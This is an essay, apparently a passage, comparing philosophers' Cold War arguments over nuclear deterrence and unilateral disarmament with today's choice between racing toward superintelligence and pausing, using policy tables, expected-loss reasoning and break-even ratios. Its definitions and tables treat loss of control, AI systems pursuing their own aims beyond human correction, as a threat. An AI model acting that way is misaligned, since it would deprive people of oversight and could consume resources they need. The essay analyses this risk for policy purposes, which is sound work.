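# Nuclear deterrence and disarmament arguments in the choice between racing and pausing AI

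## The nuclear choice and the AI choice as policy tables

Nuclear deterrence is the policy of keeping nuclear weapons and threatening retaliation to discourage a rival from attacking. The main alternative philosophers considered during the Cold War was unilateral disarmament, in which a state gives up its nuclear weapons whatever its rival does. Deterrence could lead to nuclear war, while disarmament could lead to domination, meaning lasting Soviet rule over the West or coercion it could not resist. Nobody knew how likely either outcome was, and in the 1970s and 1980s a small philosophical literature developed on what a government should do under this uncertainty.

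Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice. The country that leads in AI can develop it as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, but humans could lose control of the most capable systems. It can slow down to reduce that risk, but the rival might then become dominant. The odds are again unknown. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who reason that way about AI could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

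### The nuclear table

A policy table lists the policies open to someone, the ways the world might turn out, and the result of each combination. For example, a table for deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two policies (take it or leave it) and two ways the day might go (rain or no rain), which makes four results. Someone who knows the chance of rain, and how much worse a soaking is than carrying an umbrella for nothing, needs only the table to decide.

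The nuclear table has the same layout but contains almost none of the information. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong taught a course on the ethics of deterrence, and most of his students thought all-out nuclear war would be worse for most people in the world than Soviet domination. Defenders of deterrence usually replied that such a war was very unlikely while both sides kept their weapons, whereas disarmament would make domination much more likely. Sinnott-Armstrong explained in *The Ethics of the Bomb* (1990) that, if they were right, a government had to choose between a small chance of the worse disaster and a larger chance of the milder one. In the table, p and q stand for the chances of the two disasters, and G and L for how bad they are.

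| Policy | If things go well | If things go badly | Chance of the bad result | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Peace between two armed rivals | Nuclear war | p: no number; supposedly the smaller chance | G: no number; supposedly the greater loss |
| Unilateral disarmament | Peace, with only the rival armed | Domination by the rival | q: no number; supposedly the larger chance | L: no number; supposedly the lesser loss |

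The four cells on the right contain rankings instead of the figures that the umbrella table would have, and people disputed even the rankings. Opponents of deterrence argued that the Soviet leadership was paranoid rather than expansionist, so disarmament would probably not lead to domination, which makes q smaller. They also argued that nuclear war would harm future generations, who far outnumber the living, while Soviet rule might be temporary, which makes G larger.

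A government that picks a row in this table accepts a chance of something terrible, though one hopes that under either policy it usually would not happen. McMahan (1986) thought the old debate over whether it is better to be red or dead greatly oversimplified the issue, since no choice between policies is a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. The table also simplifies, because a disarmed country could still suffer a nuclear attack and an armed one could still give in to threats.

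### The AI table

The AI version relies on three terms. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match the most competent people in every area. *Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and humans can no longer stop or correct them. Rendall and colleagues point out that this could be a disaster even if the systems were not hostile, because they could use up resources that people need. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other actor. Much of the argument for hurrying rests on the fear that superintelligence would give a rival such a lead.

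Racing means speeding up one's own frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) to reach superintelligence before a rival does. A unilateral pause means halting or slowing that development whatever the rival does.

| Policy | If things go well | If things go badly | Chance of the bad result | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | One's own side has superintelligence and controls it | Loss of control | p: no number; no agreed ranking against q | G: no number; usually thought the greater loss |
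| Unilateral pause | The rival holds back too, or gains no decisive strategic advantage | Domination by the rival | q: no number; no agreed ranking against p | L: no number; usually thought the lesser loss |

The ranking of the losses has some support, though writers tend to mention it in passing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats defeat by a rival state and a catastrophe such as AI takeover as equally bad. It lists this as a limitation, because states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. In a footnote to *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive strategic advantage, then set the point aside.

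The ranking of the two probabilities is less certain than in the nuclear case. A defender of deterrence could point to years of armed peace as a reason to think p is small. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no comparable record for AI, and someone who expects loss of control by default will put p above q. For that person, pausing risks the disaster that is both less likely and less bad, so there is no dilemma. The AI choice has the same structure as the nuclear one only for people who think loss of control is the worse disaster but the less likely one.

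The AI table needs two more rows. One is for an agreed pause, in which rivals accept a halt or limit together with some means of checking compliance, because its bad result depends on whether someone cheats. The other is for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states hold back from superintelligence because rivals would disable the project. The row for a unilateral pause also understates the risk, because a rival that keeps racing can lose control of its own systems.

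All of these policies have advocates in late 2026, although their positions do not fit neatly into the table's rows. The most powerful advocate of racing is President Trump, who told reporters in September that "Whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The company leaders want a coordinated slowdown, as Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), and Amodei added that the United States can slow down only as far as China does not catch up (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026). That is some way from a unilateral pause. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of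 the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, goes further in its October 2025 statement, which asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in 2025.

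### Risk, uncertainty and the missing numbers

Decision theorists distinguish choices under *risk*, where the chooser knows the probabilities, from choices under *uncertainty*, where the probabilities are unknown or the chooser can only rank them. A roulette player faces risk in this sense. So, near enough, does a life insurer, who has records of millions of deaths and can say what share of sixty-year-olds will die next year without knowing which ones. (In ordinary speech "risk" covers both situations, and a phrase like "the risk of extinction" carries no promise that anyone knows the figure.)

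Both policy tables describe choices made under uncertainty. Sinnott-Armstrong noted that in the nuclear case, neither the absolute size of the harms nor their probabilities were known. He also rejected comparing only the best and worst cases, because that ignores how likely each one is. He wanted a principle that uses whatever partial information is available, and he reported that philosophers had suggested several, all controversial.

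Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's view as a table for two countries. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. After arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, they cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, which leaves the order of the four results unchanged. They warn readers not to put much weight on the figures beyond that order. Replacing the 4 with 400 would not change what the table is meant to convey, because scores of this kind show which results are worse but not how many times worse.

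A more ambitious model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), uses variables for the important cells. A state scores 1 if it reaches superintelligence first and safely. If its rival does so instead, the state scores 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (coming second is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If control fails, every state scores −C, whoever built the system, and C can be arbitrarily large. The model's conclusions depend on W and C, and the paper explores a range of values without settling on any. It does fix one probability, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a state that races and wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they note are themselves significantly uncertain. Such surveys are some evidence about p, but much weaker evidence than the insurer's mortality records.

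### The break-even ratio

Suppose for a moment that the numbers were available. The standard way to compare the rows is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Running the greater risk (deterrence in one table, racing in the other) has an expected loss of p × G. Avoiding it has an expected loss of q × L. The greater risk is worth running when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

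p × G < q × L

Dividing both sides by p × L gives

q / p > G / L

G/L, on the right, is the break-even ratio. Risking the greater disaster to avoid the lesser one is worthwhile only if the lesser one is more than G/L times as likely. If nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination, then by this reckoning deterrence makes sense only if domination after disarmament is more than ten times as likely as war under deterrence.

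The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the greater disaster has a loss of 1,000 and the lesser a loss of 50, so the break-even ratio is 20. Suppose also that the lesser disaster has a 30 percent chance (q) under the cautious policy, and the greater disaster a 2 percent chance (p) under the bold one. Then q/p is 15, which is below 20, and the cautious policy is better, with an expected loss of 15 against 20 for the bold policy. If the chance of the greater disaster is 1 percent instead, q/p doubles to 30, the bold policy's expected loss drops to 10, and the bold policy is better. The two policies have equal expected losses at 1.5 percent. Two advisers who agreed on everything else could give opposite advice because one estimated 1 percent and the other 2, and it is hard to see what evidence about a nuclear war or a superintelligence could settle which of them was right.

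If the greater disaster is worse, G/L is above 1, and if the lesser disaster is likelier, q/p is above 1. The choice depends on which ratio is larger, and rankings of severity and likelihood alone don't determine that.

The formula also assumes that the two policies are equally good when nothing goes wrong, and that the cautious policy removes the greater danger entirely. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, because a controlled superintelligence might cure diseases that would go uncured for longer under a pause. If the cautious policy removes only part of the danger, p has to stand for the part removed.

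In Roussel and colleagues' model, loss of control is worse than a safe win by 1 + C, and a safe second place is worse than a safe win by W, so the break-even ratio is (1 + C)/W. A state that thinks loss of control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), and that expects nothing from coming second (W = 1), has a ratio of 2. If it thinks loss of control is a hundred times as bad as that (C = 100), the ratio is 101. Even if domination were certain (q = 1), q/p would be only about 6.7 with p at the assumed 15 percent. So a state with a ratio of 2 might have reason to race, and a state with a ratio of 101 would not, provided that its pause removed the danger. The pause would not do so if the rival kept racing.

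The nuclear debate also produced a break-even ratio. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. As he recounts in *Immoral Risks* (1985), deterrence could therefore come out ahead only if the two-sided war was more than fifteen times less likely than the one-sided attack, and he did not believe that it was. His ratio compares deaths, and his lesser disaster was a nuclear attack, whereas the lesser disaster in the nuclear table above is Soviet domination. Using his ratio in that table would first require deciding how many deaths Soviet rule was equivalent to.

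## How philosophers judged nuclear deterrence without knowing the odds of war

Lackey's ratio of fifteen came from a debate among philosophers between 1980 and 1986. Three of them, Gregory Kavka, Douglas Lackey and Jeff McMahan, judged nuclear policies by their probable results for everyone, setting aside whether threatening to kill millions of civilians is wrong in itself. All three thought nuclear war would be worse than what might follow disarmament. Kavka still defended deterrence, while Lackey and McMahan argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons.

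### The best chance of avoiding any disaster

Kavka's article *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980) is about a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by the rival superpower. He thought that two well-known rules could not plausibly settle such a choice. One is to maximise expected utility, or expected value, which extends the expected-loss comparison above to include good results, but this rule needs figures that nobody had.

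The other rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. It needs no probabilities. In the nuclear table, the worst result of deterrence is war and the worst result of disarmament is domination, so someone who follows maximin disarms. Because maximin ignores whatever the chooser knows about likelihood, that person would disarm even if war under deterrence had a one-in-a-billion chance and domination after disarmament were certain. Maximin also gives no answer if a disarmed country might still end up in a nuclear war, because then both policies have the same worst result.

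Kavka proposed the *disaster avoidance principle*, a rule that uses only rankings. It applies under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty, when the chooser has no reliable figures for how bad or how likely the possible disasters are, but is confident about which is worse and which is likelier. Under that condition, in the wording that McMahan quotes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence." This case falls between knowing the odds and knowing nothing about them, and philosophers still treat it separately. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that the rational response to such a risk depends partly on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparative ones, or neither.

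Suppose a patient can choose between an operation that occasionally kills and a drug that more often causes blindness. Her doctors have no figures, but they are sure that death is worse than blindness and less likely. By Kavka's principle she should have the operation, because it gives her the better chance of avoiding harm. Many people would accept that advice, but they might hesitate if the drug's side effect were the loss of a foot, even though death would still be worse and less likely.

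Kavka applied the principle to the superpowers. He thought war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, and concluded that deterrence is permissible from a utilitarian point of view. But McMahan reports him as saying that if war under deterrence is likely, avoiding disaster altogether is "a rather forlorn hope", and it matters much more to keep the disaster small. So the defence of deterrence works only if the chance of war under deterrence (p) is low in absolute terms as well as lower than the chance of domination after disarmament (q).

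This conclusion supported a larger argument in Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), that a government can be right to form the intention to retaliate even if retaliating would be wrong, because the intention may prevent an attack. The argument holds only where deterrence does more good than harm, and Kavka devotes a chapter to whether it does. There he considers only two superpowers and compares disarmament with *minimum deterrence*, which means keeping the smallest arsenal that is sure to deter a nuclear attack and using it for no other purpose. He thinks minimum deterrence is far better than the policies the superpowers actually had.

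McMahan found a gap in the step from the rankings to the verdict. Each policy can lead to either disaster, so there are four chances to consider. Let r be the chance of domination in spite of deterrence, and s the chance of nuclear war in spite of disarmament. If the two disasters exclude each other, the chance of some disaster is p + r under deterrence and q + s under disarmament. Kavka's principle therefore supports deterrence only if

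p + r < q + s

Kavka assumed that p is smaller than q, but this guarantees that deterrence has the lower chance of disaster only if r is no larger than s. If r is larger than s, the order of the four chances doesn't determine which policy has the lower chance of disaster. For example, let p be 5 percent, r 3 percent and s 1 percent. If q is 6 percent, the chance of disaster is 7 percent under disarmament and 8 percent under deterrence. Raising q to 20 percent keeps the four chances in the same order, but the chance of disaster under disarmament rises to 21 percent, while under deterrence it stays at 8 percent.

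McMahan thought it quite plausible that r was larger than s. A disarmed United States would be very unlikely to end up in a large nuclear war, so s was small. The keenest supporters of deterrence kept warning that small weaknesses in the American position could let the Soviet Union coerce the country into surrender, which implies that r was not negligible. A defender of deterrence can reply that q is far larger than the other three chances. That may be true, but the reply depends on roughly how large the chances are, and Kavka introduced his principle for people who can only rank them.

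### Lackey's case from the number of deaths

In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), Lackey judged deterrence "in its present form" and American disarmament by the sort of nuclear war most likely to develop under each, which was a two-sided war under deterrence and a one-sided attack under disarmament. He based his ratio of fifteen on these two cases. Sterba adds in *Ethics and Nuclear Strategy* that Lackey's case for disarmament also relies on a comparison with "victory" and "détente" strategies, so "deterrence" covers more than one policy.

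According to Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, Lackey applied four rules (minimax, dominance, disaster avoidance and expected value) and found that all of them favour disarmament. The table below shows his comparison of the two wars as an example, counting the deaths in a one-sided attack as 1.

| Policy | The Soviet Union attacks | The Soviet Union does not attack |
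|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Two-sided war: 15 or more | 0 |
| Unilateral disarmament | One-sided attack: 1 | 0 |

*Minimax* is maximin stated in terms of losses, and it selects the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. The greatest loss is at least 15 under deterrence and 1 under disarmament, so minimax selects disarmament. The objection to maximin also applies to minimax, because the result is the same however unlikely deterrence makes a war.

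One policy has *dominance* over another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Disarmament does better in the first column of the table and equally well in the second. Dominance is a sound reason to prefer a policy only if the choice of policy does not affect which case occurs. A family could argue against repairing faulty wiring on the grounds that they will be glad to have saved the money whether or not the house burns down. This reasoning fails because the repair makes a fire less likely. Deterrence is meant to make a Soviet attack less likely, so someone who thinks it works has no reason to accept the dominance argument.

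The disaster avoidance rule takes likelihood into account. It favours disarmament in Lackey's comparison only if an attack on a disarmed United States is less likely than a two-sided war under deterrence, which a defender of deterrence would deny. So Lackey could use Kavka's own rule against him only by making a judgement about the probabilities that Kavka did not share.

Lackey has to show much less under expected value, because the threshold is then his casualty ratio of fifteen. If the chance of an attack on a disarmed country were 15 percent, deterrence would be the better choice only if it kept the chance of a two-sided war below 1 percent. Lackey could grant that a disarmed country was ten times as likely to suffer a nuclear attack and still recommend disarmament. That makes expected value the strongest of the four arguments, provided that the casualty ratio is about right. If a two-sided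 war would kill only five times as many people, the same tenfold difference would favor deterrence.

Counting expected deaths treats a small chance of many deaths as equivalent to a large chance of a few. In a note to the 1985 article, Lackey defends this with a story about a dictator holding a hundred captives. The dictator will either draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw a number that gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of executing everybody. Each captive faces a 1 percent chance of death either way, and so has little reason to prefer one arrangement. The story supports counting expected deaths when everyone who might die belongs to one group of living people. It doesn't show that a catastrophe large enough to threaten later generations is no worse than the sum of its deaths.

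### The replies of 1983 and the dispute over probabilities

In the summer of 1983, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which had published Lackey's article, printed two criticisms of it: *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament*, by the political theorist Russell Hardin, and *Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament*, by Kavka. Lackey answered both in the same issue, in *Disarmament Revisited*.

Hardin's title names mutual disarmament, an option missing from a table with two rows. Both sides would give up their weapons together. This would be better than either row if both sides kept to it, since neither would have weapons to fight a nuclear war or to coerce the other. But no government can choose it alone. Once it is a possibility, a government also has to consider whether each of the other policies makes an agreement more or less likely. A country that has already disarmed has no weapons left to bargain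 with. But its example might reassure the rival, and McMahan thought the Soviet Union might respond with large cuts, partly because many of its missiles would no longer have targets.

The participants in the exchange all took consequences seriously, but they disagreed about what the outcomes would be and how likely each was. Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, argues that with nuclear weapons, outcomes take priority over the character of actions because these weapons may bring about the worst outcome imaginable.

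In his book, Kavka argues that weaker policies might fail because deterrence has to work for decades without a single failure, including against leaders who are willing to take large risks. He accepts that the nuclear adversaries of the time were cautious and that even the possibility of serious retaliation would probably deter them. But a government might not recognise a more reckless leader in time to strengthen its policy, just as the Western democracies were slow to recognise the threat from Hitler. Kavka concludes that a country should not accept a less effective deterrent unless the moral advantages are clear. He makes this argument against milder forms of retaliation, such as striking only targets far from cities. It applies more strongly to disarmament, because a government that misjudged its rival would have to rebuild its arsenal before it could deter an attack.

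Lackey set out his view of the method in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), a review of a book by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Kenny opposed deterrence and argued that the aftermath of a nuclear war would be an evil out of proportion to any political goal. Lackey was also an opponent, but he thought this avoided the main objection, that the chance of war is small with deterrence while a Soviet nuclear attack is nearly certain without it. Since everyone agrees that deterrence is meant to prevent nuclear war, he wrote, one should compare the chances that different policies have of achieving that same good outcome. Comparing their different worst outcomes was a mistake. He thought it better to argue at length that the defenders' estimates were false than to say, as Kenny did, that nobody knows the probabilities. (Robert Goodin, another critic of deterrence, made that ignorance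 the starting point of his own case for disarmament.)

Lackey's position here is much like that of Kavka, who also compared policies by their chance of avoiding disaster. It fits poorly with minimax, which compares worst outcomes, and it makes the case for disarmament depend almost entirely on how likely disaster is under each policy. Lackey did have views about these likelihoods, and he says in the same review that the danger of nuclear blackmail is real but "very much exaggerated".

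The review also discusses minimum deterrence, because Kenny wanted to keep a few nuclear submarines as protection against blackmail. Lackey pointed out that each American submarine carried about 200 warheads, and that a few submarines could deliver the 100 megatons that some scientists thought enough to cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. Submarines were also the hardest nuclear forces to control. He still believed that relying on submarines alone was less dangerous than combining them with bombers and land-based missiles. He and Kavka therefore disagreed partly because they were judging different things. Lackey attacked the large arsenals of his day, and Kavka's later book does not defend those.

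### McMahan and the weight of future generations

McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, and it appeared three years later. He agreed with Lackey about disarmament, but he counted more than deaths and compared nuclear war with Soviet domination. The argument has seven steps, here in slightly shortened form:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and the allied countries that the war would involve, and (c) for everyone else, including the Soviet people.
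2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence as then practised will very probably prevent domination, but it has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. Replacing it with a non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely. It would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war.
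5. The other bad effects of the change would not tip the balance.
6. A policy is superior to another if it reduces the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it increases the probability of a significantly less bad one. The increase must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and any other bad effects must not outweigh the advantage.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence is therefore superior to the existing policy of deterrence.

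For people in the West (1b), McMahan argued that a nuclear war would be hard to limit and would probably kill most of them, and that most would find life under Soviet rule worth living. He replied to those who would rather die than lose their liberty that they could still choose death under Soviet domination, while a nuclear war would take the choice away from everyone who preferred to live. Respect for liberty therefore counts against risking war. For neutral countries (1c), he expected the upheaval of a war to bring authoritarian governments to power anyway. He asked readers whether they would rather be a dissident in Poland or have been one in Iran under the Shah, who had American support.

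The longest part of the essay is about future generations (1a). Some people argued that concern for our descendants could only be a reason to spare them Soviet rule. If a war prevented them from ever existing, there would be nobody to suffer the loss. McMahan replied with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Soviet takeover would change who had children together and when, so in time everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off. Any reason to protect future people from domination must then be impersonal, meaning that it doesn't depend on harm to particular people. McMahan thought that, on impersonal grounds, it must matter more that future people exist with worthwhile lives than that they escape a domination that would not last forever.

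He then offered a positive reason for bringing people into existence. Nearly everyone accepts that creating a person whose life would be utterly miserable is wrong. The most plausible explanation is that being created would be bad for that person. If coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone. So if people have a moral reason to benefit others, they have some reason to create lives worth living.

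The most plausible reply to this argument is that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, creating a miserable person can be wrong, but failing to create a happy one can't be, because nobody exists for it to be bad for. McMahan rejected this by imagining a policy that gives living people a small benefit but lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy also changes who is born, so the people living then would not otherwise have existed. Their lives are still worth living, so the policy leaves nobody worse off, yet adopting it seems wrong.

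Taken alone, this reason to create happy lives suggests that failing to settle a second planet might be as bad as extinction, because it might deprive as many possible people of life. Hardly anyone believes that. McMahan therefore added that extinction would end the development of human culture and take away the meaning of many of living people's projects. He also addressed the implication that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. He answered that quality of life matters more than numbers, and that below a certain quality no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline. He called this only the crudest sketch.

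A reader who rejects the discussion of future people can still accept step 2, though in a weaker form, because (b) and (c) also support it. The more important it is to prevent war, the larger the added risk of domination one should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. In early 1983 most scientists thought that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. By the time the essay appeared, research on nuclear winter had raised estimates of that risk, and McMahan noted that this strengthened his argument.

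Steps 3 and 4 are about probabilities. McMahan gave five reasons to think that deterrence would lead to war: weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles gave each side an incentive to strike first; each side feared that the other would make a decisive technical discovery; false alarms could start a war by mistake; other countries were following the superpowers' example; and the policy kept up mutual fear and hatred. Disarmament would weaken all of these. A Soviet missile launched by accident could not set off an exchange if the other side had no missiles to fire back.

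No nuclear war happened in the 30 years after McMahan wrote. This counts against very high estimates of p, but we can't tell from it whether p was moderate or low. Even with a 30 percent chance of war, peace would have been the more likely result, and the Soviet Union dissolved after only eight of those years.

The other half of step 4 is harder to support. McMahan conceded that disarmament might significantly increase the chance of nuclear blackmail, and that the size of the increase was "a matter of speculation". He thought several things would restrain the Soviet Union. Threats would provoke the United States into rearming and frighten other countries into building their own weapons. Even a successful threat would leave the Soviet Union trying to govern a large and hostile population. These are good reasons to doubt that domination would be certain, but they don't show that its probability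 would rise by only about as much as the probability of war would fall.

The strongest challenge to step 5 was that the Soviet Union might start a conventional war in Europe once it no longer had to fear a nuclear one. McMahan answered that NATO's European members were together richer than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and that with American help they could afford conventional forces strong enough to defeat an invasion.

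### Where the verdicts part

McMahan presented step 6 as a challenge to Kavka's principle, but both depend on the same comparison. Moving from deterrence to disarmament lowers the chance of war by p − s and raises the chance of domination by q − r. Kavka's principle supports deterrence when p + r is less than q + s, which is the same as saying that the rise is larger than the fall. So for each rule the question is how large this ratio may become before disarmament stops being the better policy:

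(q − r) / (p − s)

| Rule | Disarmament is better when the ratio is |
|---|---|
| Disaster avoidance | below 1 |
| McMahan's step 6 | not significantly above 1 |
| Expected loss | below G/L |

Suppose that disarmament lowers the chance of war by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 7. Deterrence is better under Kavka's rule. Under McMahan's, the answer depends on whether 7 is "significantly" greater than 5, and he does not define "significantly". Someone who calculates expected loss and thinks war is fifteen times as bad as domination will choose disarmament, and would switch to deterrence only if disarmament raised the chance of domination by more than 75 points.

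The table also shows that Kavka's rule ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. It gives the same answers as expected loss would if the two were equally bad. This matters little when they are close, but McMahan argues, by appeal to future generations, that one is far worse than the other. His own rule only partly accounts for this, because its limit of "not significantly above 1" stays close to 1 however much worse the greater disaster is.

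McMahan admitted that Kavka's rule might sometimes be the better guide. If domination were certain after disarmament and war had a 90 percent chance under deterrence, disarmament would pass McMahan's test, because it would raise the chance of domination by only slightly more than it lowered the chance of war. But it would also give up a 10 percent chance of escaping both disasters, which a reasonable person might want to keep.

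Kavka and Lackey disagreed even when they both used disaster avoidance, because they ranked the probabilities differently. Kavka thought the disaster that might follow disarmament was more likely than the one that might follow deterrence, and Lackey's case under that rule requires the reverse. Lackey has much more room to argue under expected value, since he can accept Kavka's ranking and dispute only the size of the gap between the probabilities.

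Lackey, Kavka and McMahan also ranked different events. The lesser disaster was a nuclear attack for Lackey and domination for Kavka and McMahan. McMahan counted a few coercive strikes on a disarmed United States as part of the harm of domination, and used "war" only for large-scale use of nuclear weapons. Lackey's ratio leaves out a surrender in which nobody dies. He regarded lives as the main consideration and discussed blackmail separately.

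Including such a surrender can reverse the result. Suppose that the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence is 2 percent and the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament is 5 percent. If the attack counts as a loss of 1 and the war as a loss of 15, the expected loss is 0.30 under deterrence and 0.05 under disarmament. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a disarmed United States gives in to threats without being attacked, and this is exactly as bad as the attack, the expected loss under disarmament rises to 0.35 and deterrence becomes the better policy. Lackey could answer that 30 percent is far too high, which is a claim about Soviet intentions, or that living under Soviet rule is not nearly as bad as a nuclear attack, which his casualty figures alone can't establish.

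## The case for racing, and whether a rival's choice depends on ours

Lackey's dominance argument for disarmament worked only if the Soviet Union was equally likely to attack whatever the United States did. Supporters of racing usually make a similar assumption, that China will try to build superintelligence whether or not the United States holds back. If they are right, an American pause would remove few of the dangers of a race and would add the danger of losing it. But if China's choice depends on what the United States does, racing could lead China to try to build superintelligence when it otherwise would not have.

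### What the supporters of racing argue

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He did not think a nuclear arsenal would protect the loser of the race, because he claimed that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones (reported in Goldstein and Salib, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025).

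Aschenbrenner also doubted that a treaty would hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling the hope for one "fanciful". He argued that any government worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Either side could break out of an agreement by starting an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Each side would fear that the other was about to start one.

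He argued that a lead would help with safety because, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to delay while researchers do more work on *alignment*, or getting AI systems to act as their designers intend. It can also negotiate from strength and bring its rivals into an international safety regime. A country that is level with its rival can't delay without falling behind.

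*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes a related proposal that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in October 2024. He called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. His call in September 2026 for a slowdown within the American lead over China is at most a partial reversal, because using a lead to slow down is what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing it in.

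Hunter Ash made a newer argument in a 2026 post on X, which the LessWrong essay also quotes. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can wait and retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that if AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has paused would then have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 percent.

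The American government has adopted much of this view. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. President Trump said "America is going to win it" in a speech quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to lead.

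### What a lead could achieve

A lead improves safety only if its holder gives up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's argument also has an internal tension, because a government that believes falling a few months behind would be fatal will be reluctant to give up a few months of its lead, especially if it is unsure how large the lead is.

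Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability. Supporters of racing reply that slower development would slow safety research too, because researchers need to study advanced systems and can use them as assistants. This reply is good for technical problems but weaker for political ones, such as persuading the loser of a race not to start a war, since better AI does little to speed up diplomacy or legislation.

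The winner's gains are also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple, that most are not connected to networks, and that submarines are hard to hear through churning seawater. If nuclear deterrence survives, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world, but it could still defend its own territory. If AI threatens nuclear arsenals, their owners may turn to automatic launch systems or give more people authority to launch. Either step would make an accidental war more likely, whoever was winning the race.

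Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A country might need to be at capability level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and spies can keep the gap small by stealing the leading model. The best reply in favor of racing is probably that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap before the spies caught up. But very rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its systems has no strategic advantage.

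### The prisoner's dilemma and its revisions

Laid out as a table, the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give to the racer's view are:

| One's own country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |

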